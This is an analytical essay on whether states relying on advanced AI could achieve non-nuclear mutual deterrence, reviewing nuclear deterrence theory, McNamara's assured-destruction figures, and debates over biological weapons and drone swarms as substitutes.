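# Non-nuclear mutual vulnerability between AI-armed states

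## What nuclear deterrence requires

Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is a relationship between two hostile states in which each can destroy the other's society even after suffering a surprise attack. Striking first makes no sense, because the victim's surviving weapons would ruin the attacker. The United States and the Soviet Union were in this position for much of the Cold War, and the United States and Russia still are. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, detested the official policy of "assured destruction" and in 1969 added the word "mutual" so that the acronym would mock it.

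Some strategists ask whether states with advanced artificial intelligence could deter each other as nuclear powers do, but without nuclear weapons. An AI-armed state is one whose military, research and industry depend heavily on advanced AI. AI may help such a state find new ways to do harm, but depending on it also gives enemies more to attack, from data centres to automated factories. The candidate threats are engineered pathogens, mass drone swarms, attacks on automated infrastructure, and AI-enabled sabotage of industry. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal roundtable on emerging technologies, warn that new weapons may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons. Matching one such effect is easier than meeting all the requirements of deterrence.

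In 1946, within a year of Hiroshima, the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that armed forces, which had existed chiefly to win wars, would now have to exist chiefly to avert them. The economist Thomas Schelling later supplied much of the theory of deterrence. Force can take territory or disarm an enemy, but it can also simply hurt, and Schelling treated the power to hurt as a form of bargaining power that works best when held in reserve.

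### Punishment, denial and the second strike

Deterrence discourages an act either by threatening to impose costs afterwards (punishment) or by making the act unlikely to succeed (denial). A state practises denial if it can keep its power grid running through a cyberattack, and punishment if it threatens to black out the attacker's cities in return. MAD relies almost entirely on punishment, since neither side can do much to stop the other's missiles.

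Planners also distinguish countervalue strikes, which aim at an enemy's people and economy, from counterforce strikes, which aim at its weapons and command. Cities are large and do not move, so a countervalue threat needs few weapons. A counterforce threat needs many accurate ones, and it frightens the other side more, because a state able to destroy its enemy's weapons may want to do so before they are launched.

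A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war, but "first-strike capability" usually means more than the ability to attack first. In *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), a speech given as US Secretary of Defense, McNamara defined it as the ability to eliminate the victim's retaliatory forces. A country has second-strike capability if it has forces that can survive such an attack and still retaliate. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), by RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter, made second-strike capability central to the study of nuclear deterrence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's article of the same name summarizes the argument that a country must base its deterrent on the forces it would have left after an attack, so a huge bomber fleet parked on a few airfields is a poor deterrent and a tempting target.

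Stable deterrence requires secure forces on both sides, and McNamara accepted this. When the Soviet Union began to put its missiles in protected silos, he told Congress that this did not necessarily hurt the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), a digest of his statements, records his view that a Soviet government confident its missiles would survive had "less pressure" to fire them early in a crisis.

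### When a threat deters

The basic condition fits on one line. Let *G* be what a state expects to gain by attacking, compared with holding back. Let *C* be the cost of the punishment, and *p* the probability that the punishment arrives. The threat deters if

*p* × *C* > *G*

Suppose a government values a disputed province at 10 units and expects retaliation to do 100 units of damage. If it thinks retaliation has an even chance of coming, the expected damage is 50, which exceeds the gain. If it puts the chance at 5 percent, the expected damage is 5 and the attack is worthwhile. The break-even point is 10 percent. If the damage is 1,000, representing the destruction of the attacker's society, the break-even probability falls to 1 percent. If it is 20, a bad but bearable loss, the defender must convince the attacker that retaliation is more likely than not.

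So a nuclear threat can survive a lot of doubt, and a weaker threat cannot. That asymmetry matters for every non-nuclear candidate.

All three numbers in the formula are the attacker's estimates, so a real capability does not deter an attacker who does not believe in it. *G* can also change. A government that expects to lose a war, or expects an attack at any moment, may see holding back as worse than striking. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, on forces for 1968–72, McNamara wanted a threat strong enough to deter even in such a crisis. Leaders also do not always calculate. Trinkunas and Lin point to findings in behavioural psychology that departures from rational choice are large and systematic, especially under time pressure. A threat that only just satisfies the condition is therefore weak.

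### McNamara's yardstick

McNamara's Pentagon gave official figures for how large *C* must be. In a late 1964 memorandum, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, McNamara conceded that nobody could give a precise answer, but judged it "reasonable" to assume that killing about 25 percent of the Soviet population (55 million people) and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would end the Soviet Union as a national society. The figures later came down to 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011), a short history by the arms-control scholar Michael Krepon. People usually quote this later version, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period traces to McNamara's annual statements to Congress, including the one of January 1968.

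The numbers sit where they do partly because of a curve. The Department of Defense estimated what one-megaton warheads would do to Soviet cities, assuming little protection against fallout:

| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 50% |
| 200 | 19% | 65% |
| 400 | 28% | 74% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 45% | 79% |
| 1,600 | 49% | 80% |

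Beyond 400 warheads, each additional warhead does much less damage because the big cities have already been destroyed. Doubling to 800 raises the share of the population killed by about ten percentage points and the share of industry destroyed by about three. Beyond roughly 850, each new warhead would fall on a town of fewer than 20,000 people. The political scientist Robert Jervis later argued more generally that once each side can destroy the other, numerical superiority loses most of its meaning.

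McNamara also adopted assured destruction to control the budget. He had first favoured a "no cities" strategy of aiming at Soviet forces, and the Air Force responded by asking for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles. William Kaufmann, one of his aides, recalled that McNamara kept asking what the limit was. A target list of cities provided one. In a 1996 interview reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Kaufmann called assured destruction a white lie and "a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily". Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, insisted that his planners never targeted cities as such.

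McNamara's figures, then, were a guide to how many weapons to buy. They were not based on evidence about what Soviet leaders would have found unbearable, and other officials had chosen different thresholds. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* reports that Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy in the late 1950s, thought 232 warheads would destroy the Soviet Union, and that General Maxwell Taylor thought in 1960 that "a few hundred" missiles would deter it. McNamara's figures are still the best-known benchmark for "destruction" in "assured destruction", but they are probably far too high as an estimate of the least harm that deters.

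### Six tests

A threat can fail the condition because the punishment is too small, because it may never arrive, or because the other side misjudges it. Those failures yield six tests for any weapon that might replace nuclear ones.

The first requirement is that the threatened damage be large enough to deter. Nuclear weapons meet it easily. Missiles launched from the United States could reach Soviet targets in under an hour, and planners could calculate the damage from the size of the warhead and the size of the city. With weaker threats, it is less clear how much damage is enough, a question strategists were already asking in the 1950s. *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1959) asked whether a guarantee of "only" 10 million Russian dead would be enough to deter a general war.

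Wohlstetter insisted that a nuclear deterrent be judged by whether it could survive an enemy attack. McNamara told the Senate in 1966 that if the Soviet Union attacked American strategic forces with its whole available missile force around 1970, more than half of them would survive. Silos, dispersal and above all submarines at sea made that possible.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, challenge this confidence in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). They argue that the computer revolution has undercut both traditional ways of protecting an arsenal, because accurate weapons can destroy hardened targets and remote sensing can find hidden ones. On this view, an arsenal's ability to survive an attack is temporary, and each government has to keep working to maintain it as technology changes. Lieber and Press (2016) also argue that mutual destruction may be assured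 between some pairs of nuclear states and not others. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas disputed the 2017 argument in a *Correspondence* (2019). Trinkunas and Lin see some added risk to mobile missiles and submarines from AI-driven surveillance, but they note that defenders can feed false data to sensors and corrupt the data used to train the AI.

*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a 2023 Japanese defence-institute chapter, attributes to optimists the argument that even a vulnerable arsenal deters a good deal. For example, if retaliation would do 1,000 units of damage and the prize is worth 10, an attacker needs to be more than 99 percent sure of a clean disarming strike. The argument is strong for nuclear weapons in calm times. It is weaker in a crisis, when a state with exposed forces has its own reason to fire early, and it offers little reassurance to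 a state whose retaliation would do only 20 units of damage.

The third requirement is attribution, because a state can punish an attacker only if it knows who attacked. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory observe that an aggressor holds back only if it thinks it might get caught. A nuclear attacker could not expect to go unidentified, because satellites detect launches and investigators can study nuclear material forensically. They doubt that the same is true of sophisticated cyberattacks or of biological weapons that take a long time to show their effects.

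Deterrence also depends on control, meaning whether the user can decide where and when the harm falls and can keep it off itself and its allies. A leader who fears blowback, or harm to their own side, will hesitate to retaliate, and an enemy who knows this will lower its estimate of *p*. Nuclear weapons can be controlled well, though not perfectly. A warhead explodes where its owner sends it and does not spread from target to target, but its fallout drifts. The Department of Defense estimated that, after missiles had hit Soviet cities, bombers sent against Soviet military sites would kill about as many people through fallout alone as they would by attacking the remaining cities. Control also covers the chain of command. McNamara wanted a command system that could survive an attack, so that a president could still choose what to do with the remaining weapons.

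Communication is the fifth test, because a threat cannot deter an adversary who does not know about it. In a 1967 speech in San Francisco, McNamara listed 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 41 submarines with 656 missile launchers and about 600 bombers, and said that 400 warheads would kill over a third of the Soviet population. Disclosing this did not make the weapons less effective. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that McNamara's strategy depended on informing potential enemies as fully as possible of American capabilities and intentions. Some other weapons stop working once the target knows about them, which creates a signalling paradox that did not arise with missiles in silos.

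The last test is durability against defences. Leakage, the share of attacking weapons that gets through, has to stay high enough for the damage to remain unacceptable as the other side adapts. The Department of Defense calculated what this would require for an attack on about 150 Soviet cities. Without Soviet missile defences, the United States would need 540 Minuteman launchers. If the Soviet Union defended 15 cities and also aimed 300 of its own missiles at the Minuteman silos, the requirement rose to 950 and the five-year cost from $2.6 billion to $4.5 billion, which was expensive but easily affordable. McNamara also concluded that the Soviet Union could stop the United States from assuring the survival of more than 80 percent of its people, and could do so for substantially less than the extra American defences would cost. By 1972 President Nixon had accepted the same reasoning, and the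 two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

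## The view that non-nuclear weapons can assure destruction

Some writers think that non-nuclear weapons could meet these requirements, or enough of them to deter. The political scientist Susan Martin made this case for biological weapons in 2002. She thought that recent science had not made them very useful on the battlefield, and concluded that states wanted them because they could deter.

### A small chance of terrible retaliation

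Martin granted that a biological attack is harder to predict than a nuclear one, but argued that its potential harm is great enough to compensate, so even a small chance of successful retaliation should deter an attack on a state's vital interests.

A very large *C* can satisfy the condition *p* × *C* > *G* even when *p* is small, as it does for a vulnerable nuclear arsenal. If the prize *G* is worth 10 units and the damage *C* is 1,000, the threat of retaliation deters an invasion when *p* is one in ten but not when it is one in 200. A small state therefore does not need an arsenal that matches its enemy's, or even a reliable one, but Martin's case depends on how far an attacker's precautions can lower *p*.

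Martin also thought that the spread of these weapons might bring a "biological revolution" comparable to the nuclear one among the major powers. If states that can ruin each other avoid war, more such states could mean fewer wars. Few governments would believe a threat to start an epidemic over a fishing dispute, so the argument applies only when vital interests are at stake.

Later writers disagree about how newer biotechnology affects the argument. Galamas (2008), in *Biological Weapons, Nuclear Weapons and Deterrence*, suggested that it might strengthen biological deterrence. Biberman, in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, instead expects engineered pathogens to undermine deterrence because victims could not reliably detect or trace them.

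### Deterrence without nuclear winter

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, came to biological weapons through a different concern. *Winter-Safe Deterrence* (Baum 2015) begins with the harm that a nuclear war would do to countries outside it. Smoke from burning cities can rise above the clouds, where rain cannot wash it out. It then spreads around the planet and blocks sunlight for a decade or more, which reduces harvests everywhere. In the best-studied scenario, India and Pakistan each drop 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons on the other's cities. Models estimate cooling of about 1.25°C within a year and crop losses of around 10 to 30 percent in China and the American Midwest. One analysis estimated that at least two billion people would be at risk of starvation.

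Baum proposed a limit of about 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons for the whole world. He wrote that nobody knows how small a safe arsenal would be, mainly because there is so little research on how people would cope. He considered a permanent collapse of civilization so bad that even a small chance of it was worth avoiding. He therefore set the limit at half the number of weapons in the India–Pakistan scenario, without deriving it from a model. Further research might allow a higher limit.

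At the time, every nuclear-armed state except North Korea alone held more than 50 weapons. The most common estimates of what one state needs for deterrence ranged from about 100 to 500. Even the lowest estimate, ten weapons that would survive an attack, added up to too many across all the nuclear states. To keep deterring each other, governments would have to rely partly on something other than nuclear weapons.

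Baum started from the same basic condition as the nuclear strategists and set four technical criteria:

- The deterrent must be visible to the other side.
- Announcing it must not let the other side defend against it.
- It must survive a first strike, and announcing it must not expose it to one.
- Its effects must be local, or at most mild elsewhere.

He also hoped that a new deterrent would not spread easily to more countries, weaken the existing nuclear powers or unsettle the international system. But he did not think it had to be attractive in itself, as long as governments preferred it to large nuclear arsenals. Attribution is not among the four criteria, although it counted heavily against some candidates. The table lists the candidates in rough order of promise.

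| Candidate | What it threatens | Main weakness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons that explode at high altitude and destroy electrical equipment | Infrastructure | Little research on the effects on society; might disable command systems | Most promising against infrastructure |
| Neutron bombs (nuclear weapons that kill mainly by radiation) exploding at altitude | People | Shelters protect people; could cause nuclear winter if used near the ground | Among the most promising against people |
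| Non-contagious biological weapons | People | Civil defence, anonymous use, spread to more states | Among the most promising against people |
| Small nuclear arsenals | People and infrastructure | Tempting to attack first | Useful in combination |
| Conventional forces, including fast long-range missiles | Mainly military targets and leaders | Harm builds up slowly | Useful in combination |
| Chemical weapons | People | Civil defence | Less promising than non-contagious biological weapons |
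| Cyber weapons | Infrastructure | Need for secrecy; poor attribution | Not promising |
| Contagious biological weapons | People worldwide | Could cause a global catastrophe | Ruled out |

Two of the three leading candidates are nuclear weapons, so they might avoid nuclear winter but would not replace nuclear deterrence. Non-nuclear electromagnetic weapons existed, but Baum put their range at about a mile at most, too short to threaten a country. The non-nuclear part of his case therefore rested on non-contagious biological weapons, which an international treaty bans. He thought biological weapons might be the only existing non-nuclear technology able to threaten widespread civilian deaths.

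He called the result tentative, partly because he had focused on technical questions and largely set aside political acceptability. His summary for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Deterrence, without nuclear winter* (2015), urged governments not to proceed without more careful study. He acknowledged that less destructive deterrents might tempt states into more frequent small wars. He judged this better than one war from which humanity might never recover, but admitted that this would be little comfort to the people killed.

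### What Baum gave up

The summary caused an uproar among specialists in biological weapons, and the *Bulletin* invited five of them to a written roundtable. Their objections included the weapons' uncertain effects, the availability of defences and the need for secrecy. The medical historian Martin Furmanski (2015) questioned whether such weapons would deter at all.

Baum's *Debate Page*, a record of the dispute, lists two replies in the roundtable, dated 20 March and 2 April 2015. The *Bulletin*'s newsletter, which Kearney (2015) reposted, summarized the first reply in a single point, that nuclear winter is the biggest danger from large arsenals. That August, Baum (2015) answered other critics at greater length in an academic journal article, *Winter-safe deterrence as a practical contribution to reducing nuclear winter risk*, welcoming the criticism and calling the discussion productive.

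However, Baum changed his mind about the weapons. According to the record of the dispute, non-contagious biological weapons are "not so promising after all". In *Preventing Nuclear Winter*, a talk for a storytelling podcast, Baum (2017) still disagreed with some of the critics because he thought nuclear winter could be worse than biological weapons. But he no longer called for using biological weapons to reduce the risk of nuclear winter. A state that strikes first and expects biological retaliation can protect its own population beforehand.

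Baum's original article had listed this as a serious drawback, though he later described it as a technical point he had missed. The critics seem to have persuaded him to give it more weight. It deserves that weight because assured destruction, by definition, requires the ability to retaliate after a first strike. Without biological weapons, his list contains no non-nuclear weapon that he thought could threaten mass destruction by itself.

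### What AI might add

Martin and Baum were not writing about AI. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that swarms of small autonomous drones could become a new kind of weapon of mass destruction. He thinks a swarm could besiege a whole city, killing many people at once and then keeping survivors indoors and relief workers out.

Choussat's main strategic claim is that such a swarm would be a more controllable deterrent than chemical or biological weapons. Chemical weapons cause extreme fear but are hard to use against an entire city, so they invite escalation without threatening enough destruction. Biological weapons are too destructive, endanger their user as well as the victim, and take effect slowly and invisibly. A swarm could do grave harm to one city without the harm spreading beyond it. Choussat's word "precise" can describe only the area attacked, since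 the drones he has in mind would kill indiscriminately inside it.

He also expects the threat to hold up against defences. Jamming cuts a drone off from its pilot or its navigation signal, and a fully autonomous drone needs neither. Open spaces in cities leave people exposed, while crowding blocks a defender's line of fire.

The United States and China would probably build such drones first, but Choussat thinks they would gain little beyond another way to deter an invasion of Taiwan, cheaper assassinations and parity with each other's drone forces. Weaker states would benefit most, because they could threaten a superpower without nuclear weapons. It would be hard to stop them with export controls, because the parts are ordinary consumer goods and drones have many legitimate uses. Choussat therefore offers little support for the idea that swarms would give two AI-armed great powers new leverage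 over each other.

Choussat and Martin both imagine small states acquiring the means to frighten large ones. Martin expected states to become more cautious as such weapons spread. Choussat, who warns against swarms and wants governments to invest in non-proliferation and defence, instead foresees "constant and extreme geopolitical tension". He also expects terrorist groups to obtain swarms, and a group with no territory to lose is hard to deter by punishment.

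*Imagining Deterrence Without Nuclear Weapons* (2024), an essay on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, The Strategist, proposes a "disarming strike" with conventional and cyber weapons against an enemy's leadership, communications, logistics and main weapons. The aim is to disable much of the enemy's military rather than destroy cities, and to avoid killing large numbers of people. AI would find targets and coordinate the strike within minutes. It would also guide hidden, dispersed drones that could survive an attack and retaliate. If both sides had these abilities, the result would be "mutually assured debilitation".

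Those two uses of AI are in tension. AI that can quickly find an enemy's important forces may also find its hidden drones, and if the drones stay hidden, the strike has not disarmed the enemy. Both claims can hold only if each side can wreck the other's main forces but not its retaliatory reserve, and the essay gives no reason to expect technology to produce that balance. The essay also suggests that an aggressor might hesitate if its forces could be paralysed before it attacked. That is a counterforce threat, and a government facing one has a reason to strike early. The essay acknowledges several other dangers, including hacking, AI errors and a lower threshold for starting a war.

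The Belgian political scientist Tom Sauer is more optimistic about conventional weapons. In *The Potentially Revolutionary Impact of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (2024), he argued that these weapons, combined with new technologies, might transform nuclear deterrence. In *The ultimate deterrent* (2025), he suggested that they could eventually replace nuclear arsenals. He argues in part that using nuclear weapons would violate humanitarian law, which makes the threat to use them harder to believe.

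In terms of the condition, a conventional threat has a smaller *C* but a larger *p* than a nuclear one. Retaliation with an 80 percent chance of doing 50 units of damage has an expected damage of 40 units, while retaliation with a 3 percent chance of doing 1,000 units has an expected damage of 30. Trading damage for likelihood can work in theory, but it gives up assured destruction in McNamara's sense.

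### The claims against the six tests

In the table, "left open" means that the argument does not establish the point, which could still be true. The column for Baum describes his 2015 position, before he withdrew his support for biological weapons.

| Test | Martin's probability argument | Baum | Choussat | The Strategist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Met, despite uncertain effects | Met tentatively by the leading candidates | Met by besieging a city | Met by disabling armed forces |
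| Survival | A small chance of retaliation is enough | Met by high-altitude nuclear weapons if command systems survive | Left open | Met by hidden, dispersed drones |
| Attribution | Left open | No special problem for high-altitude nuclear weapons; a problem for biological and cyber weapons | Left open | Left open |
| Control | Left open | Met if contagious weapons are excluded | Met, because the harm stays in one city | Met by precise targeting, with some risk of AI error |
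| Communication | Left open | Met by high-altitude nuclear weapons; a problem for cyber weapons and, to a lesser extent, biological ones | Left open | Met without full disclosure |
| Durability against defences | Left open | Largely met by high-altitude nuclear weapons; doubtful for biological weapons | Met, because cities are hard to protect | Left open |

Choussat gives no estimate of deaths, so his claim about damage is a judgement based on the scenario. The Strategist's essay also predicts that AI will help shoot down incoming missiles, which would weaken the retaliation that mutual debilitation requires.

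None of the four shows that a state attacked with a non-nuclear weapon could identify its attacker. This matters less when the war starts with an invasion, the case Martin's argument fits best, because the victim would know whose army it was. It matters much more between two AI-armed states that could each start a war with a pathogen or a cyberattack.

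## The view that only nuclear weapons can assure destruction

In *Pathogens as Weapons*, Koblentz (2004), then a doctoral student at MIT, replied directly to Martin's case for biological deterrence. He accepted that a biological attack could, in the right conditions, kill as many people as a nuclear weapon, but denied that the two weapons had the same political effect. He argued that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they were destructive and reliable, there was no effective defence against them, and their delivery systems could survive an attack. A state could do unacceptable damage with pathogens, he argued, but it could not be assured of doing so.

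### Why the retaliator has it worse

Koblentz's first objection is that the effects of biological weapons are uncertain. Weapons scientists know what a given amount of blast, heat or radiation does to people and buildings, but the effects of a biological weapon are delayed and variable, and hardly any government has experience using one. A realistic rehearsal would require experimenting on people on a huge scale.

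An attacker can reduce this uncertainty by choosing when to strike. A retaliator may not have that choice, because the enemy's attack largely determines when and where it must strike back. The same weapon is therefore more dependable in a first strike than in a second, which is the opposite of what deterrence requires.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much weaker a weapon could be in retaliation than in a surprise attack. Suppose a surprise attack has a 60 percent chance of doing 500 units of damage, for an expected loss of 300. In retaliation, bad timing cuts the chance to 20 percent and the enemy's precautions cut the damage to 100, so the expected loss is 20. A government seeking a gain worth 50 units would not be deterred by that retaliation, although it would have good reason to fear the same weapon in a surprise attack.

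The second objection is that masks, vaccines and drugs can limit the harm from a pathogen, while nothing comparable works against a nuclear explosion. Koblentz thought that a state did not need to keep such defences at full readiness, because their availability alone would stop its enemy from relying on its ability to retaliate. He limited the point to large, advanced states facing less sophisticated ones, so it would not apply to two AI-armed states of similar ability.

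The third objection, secrecy, also follows from defences. If the other side can prepare, an attack depends on surprise, so a government cannot say much about what it has. According to Koblentz, Iraq and North Korea each relied on biological threats that their enemies did not know about. He borrowed a comparison from Robert Jervis, who had found a nineteenth-century newspaper complaining that concealed knives and sword canes were "fit only for attack". Secrecy is also a poor way to protect a force, because one senior defector can expose a whole programme.

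### The roundtable of 2015

Baum's proposal for non-contagious biological weapons revived these objections. In the *Bulletin* roundtable, *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Koblentz, 2015) added a legal difficulty. To make its threat believable, a government would have to admit that it was breaking international law and describe its weapons in enough detail to help the other side prepare. McNamara did not face this problem when he described the American missile force.

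Furmanski drew on the American biological weapons programme of 1942 to 1969. The weather and other conditions could each change an attack's effect by several orders of magnitude, so a few unfavourable ones could make it fail. The armed services showed little enthusiasm, apart from the Chemical Corps, which sponsored the programme. He also warned that published casualty estimates usually describe the most damaging case, and that careers and budgets had depended on alarming officials who knew little science. The services' indifference is weaker evidence against biological weapons than it looks, since they already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme soon after the United States ended its own.

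Gigi Kwik Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist, conceded more to Baum in *The biological weapons ban increases US security* (2015). Gronvall thought that even non-contagious weapons might rival nuclear ones in lethality, and cited a 1968 American test at sea that killed monkeys 50 miles downwind. Furmanski thought caged animals were a poor guide to how people in modern buildings would fare. Gronvall still opposed lifting the ban, because most countries could make such weapons and they would spread quickly. A follow-up essay, *Deterring conflict, getting to zero* (2015), argued that governments would in practice add biological weapons to their nuclear arsenals instead of replacing them, so the risk of nuclear winter would remain.

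Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University contributed two essays that Baum lists in his record of the debate. The title of one refers to "the unsuitability of bioweapons as a deterrent". Edwards (2015), the fifth critic, was less hostile. In *The "false allure" of biological weapons deterrence*, he left the technical questions to the others and treated Baum's paper as a provocative thought experiment. He worried that the features that make these weapons abominable may also make them appealing. That is a good reason to protect the ban, but, like Gronvall's point about proliferation, it does not show that a biological threat would fail to deter.

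Newer technology may weaken the objection from uncertainty. NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues that AI tools and synthetic biology could give users more control over a pathogen. It regards the earlier lack of control as the main practical reason states held back. But more control would help a first striker at least as much as a retaliator, and it would not let the retaliator choose when to strike. It could therefore remove a reason for restraint without making a second strike dependable.

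### Drone swarms as a deterrent

*Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies, reached a similar conclusion about a very different weapon. Kallenborn defined a true swarm as drones that adjust their behaviour by communicating with one another. He counted armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction because they could kill on a large scale and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. He then asked whether they could fill the traditional roles of such weapons, judging them on harm, defences, stealth and persistence.

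Drone swarms are well suited to causing harm. A state can adjust a swarm's size to suit its purpose, which would let it escalate gradually, and swarms work much faster than a disease. The main problem is defences, because the threat is not reliable if the other side thinks it can stop the attack. Kallenborn cited a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market and listed possible countermeasures ranging from nets to lasers.

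Stealth helps a deterrent force survive a first strike and then reach its target, but thousands of drones are easy to see and hear. Persistence, the ability to continue threatening an area, depends heavily on batteries and the weather, but it matters more for keeping an enemy out of an area than for threatening punishment.

Kallenborn calls swarms "a poor strategic deterrent" in his abstract, but in his analysis he says more mildly that swarms could deter, though nuclear weapons are likely to remain more reliable. Even that view depends on defences whose value he admitted was uncertain. Some were still in development, and those on sale protect only the cities that have bought them. As Choussat noted, a fully autonomous swarm has no pilot's signal to jam, although an enemy might still jam the links between its drones. Kallenborn's verdict is also a forecast, because he wrote in 2020, when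 nobody appeared to have used a true swarm in war.

### Vulnerability without deterrence

A harsher version of the argument holds that these weapons make war more likely, because they let each side gravely harm the other without giving either a reliable way to prevent that harm.

The danger comes from the gap between a first strike and a second. Let *F* be the harm a state would suffer in a surprise attack, *R* the harm it would suffer in retaliation if it struck first, and *q* the chance, as its own leaders see it, that the enemy is about to attack. Waiting is the better choice as long as

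*q* × *F* < *R*

Between two states with secure nuclear forces, *F* and *R* might both be 1,000, so waiting is better unless the attack is certain. With the invented figures for a pathogen, *F* is 300 and *R* is 20, so a suspected chance of attack of about 7 percent is enough to make striking first look better. This calculation assumes that striking first would prevent the enemy's attack, and it leaves out other reasons for restraint, such as the enemy's nuclear weapons. But it shows why a weapon suited to surprise attack can endanger both sides.

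Koblentz expected some governments to reason this way, especially if they feared an anonymous attack or an enemy that no threat could deter. His example is the American cruise missile strike of August 1998 on al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that US officials linked to chemical weapons for al-Qaeda. Officials doubted both the intelligence and the legal basis for the strike. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, asked what they would say if they spared the plant and someone then released nerve gas in the New York subway. The case shows that fear of an attack can outweigh such doubts, but it is a weak precedent for two AI-armed states because Sudan had little ability to retaliate.

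Secrecy makes *q* hard to judge. Koblentz thought American intelligence had underestimated Iraq's biological programme before the 1991 war and overestimated it before the 2003 invasion. Leaders may not know what their own side is doing. When Mikhail Gorbachev secretly ordered a halt to Soviet biological weapons work in May 1990, the head of the organisation responsible had a loophole written into the decree and then kept the decree from his own institutes. Gorbachev may have been misled himself, and an adversary who took his word would have been misled too.

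Koblentz asked whether a state could use pathogens to deter others. In *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, Biberman asks whether a state could deter others from using them, and is even more pessimistic. Biberman stresses that attacks would be hard to detect in advance as well as hard to trace, because engineered pathogens could take countless forms, while nuclear weapons come in two main types. Biberman also fears a "cry wolf effect", in which governments may ignore a real alarm after enough false ones. Russia accused the United States in 2022 of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Chinese officials suggested that COVID-19 came from a US Army laboratory. Biberman concludes that only diplomacy is left, including a stronger treaty with formal verification.

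Better defences would not easily solve this. *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that responding well after an attack does not harm the attacker enough to deter it. That is compatible with Koblentz's view that defences may be good enough to spoil an expected retaliation but not good enough to make a surprise attack pointless.

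The essays that Trinkunas and Lin introduce are mainly about how new technologies affect nuclear deterrence. An attacker might use non-nuclear weapons to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces, hoping the enemy would hesitate to respond with nuclear weapons. A government that feared this might launch its missiles at the first warning of an attack, or let commanders in the field fire without further orders. An attack on satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces could look like the start of a nuclear war.

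False alarms are an old problem. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a bear at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alerts across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signaling that war had begun. An officer caught the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

Trinkunas and Lin describe their contributors as "collectively pessimistic in the short to medium term", but their own account of the war in Ukraine is more mixed. They note that the use of new weapons there had not led to nuclear escalation, and that Ukraine had used drones against Russia's Black Sea fleet and oil industry despite Russian nuclear threats. This suggests that a state without nuclear weapons can do heavy damage to one that has them, but it is not yet evidence of deterrence, since Russia invaded anyway.

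### How much the argument proves

Koblentz is right that biological weapons do not provide strategic deterrence, if that means the assured ability to do unacceptable damage after a surprise attack. But the condition for deterrence, *p* × *C* > *G*, does not require certainty, and he conceded that biological weapons might deter an enemy from using the same weapons or add to a state's general deterrent. His argument therefore refutes the claim that they could replace nuclear weapons, but leaves open whether they have some deterrent effect.

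Martin is therefore still right that a small chance of terrible retaliation can deter, but only if the government being threatened takes unlikely outcomes seriously. A government that planned only for the most likely outcome would attack anyway, so an unreliable threat is weakest against the governments that most need deterring. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that this kind of overconfidence may have shaped Russia's decision to invade Ukraine.

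Koblentz also says more about the retaliator's confidence than about the attacker's beliefs, which decide whether a threat deters. An attacker who relies on defences has to guess which pathogen the retaliator will use because, by Koblentz's own account, most defences work against particular agents, and protecting a population against all of them is not feasible. If two states were equally advanced, neither could be sure that its retaliation would succeed or that its defences would protect it.

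The claim that only nuclear weapons can assure destruction is also broader than what these critics argued. Koblentz wrote about pathogens and Kallenborn about swarms, and neither assessed a state that held several unreliable threats at once. If three threats each have a 20 percent chance of getting through, and the chances are independent, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one does.

The harsher claim holds up better against these replies, because it is compatible with non-nuclear threats deterring to some degree. It requires only a large gap between the damage from a surprise attack and the damage from retaliation, and for pathogens all three of Koblentz's objections widen that gap. The gap may be narrower for drone swarms, since air defences that are always on duty would face both the first strike and the second.

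## The view that non-nuclear threats deter without assuring destruction

A more modest position between these two is that a threat that could never ruin a society may still stop a government from doing a particular thing. In the condition *p* × *C* > *G*, a small *C* is enough when *G* is small. China and Russia have both built forces partly on this reasoning, and three American writers have proposed a related idea for the race to build advanced AI.

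### China's substitute for nuclear threats

A government with a nuclear-armed enemy may want to use or threaten force without starting a nuclear war. The political scientist Fiona Cunningham calls this the limited war dilemma. In a talk for the UCLA Burkle Center about the 2025 book *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Cunningham said that most nuclear states have handled it in one of two ways. Some build conventional forces that can win outright, as the United States did after the Cold War. Others, such as Pakistan and Russia, threaten to use nuclear weapons first. Neither approach suited China in the 1990s, because its conventional forces were far weaker than America's and its leaders doubted that a nuclear power would believe a threat of nuclear first use.

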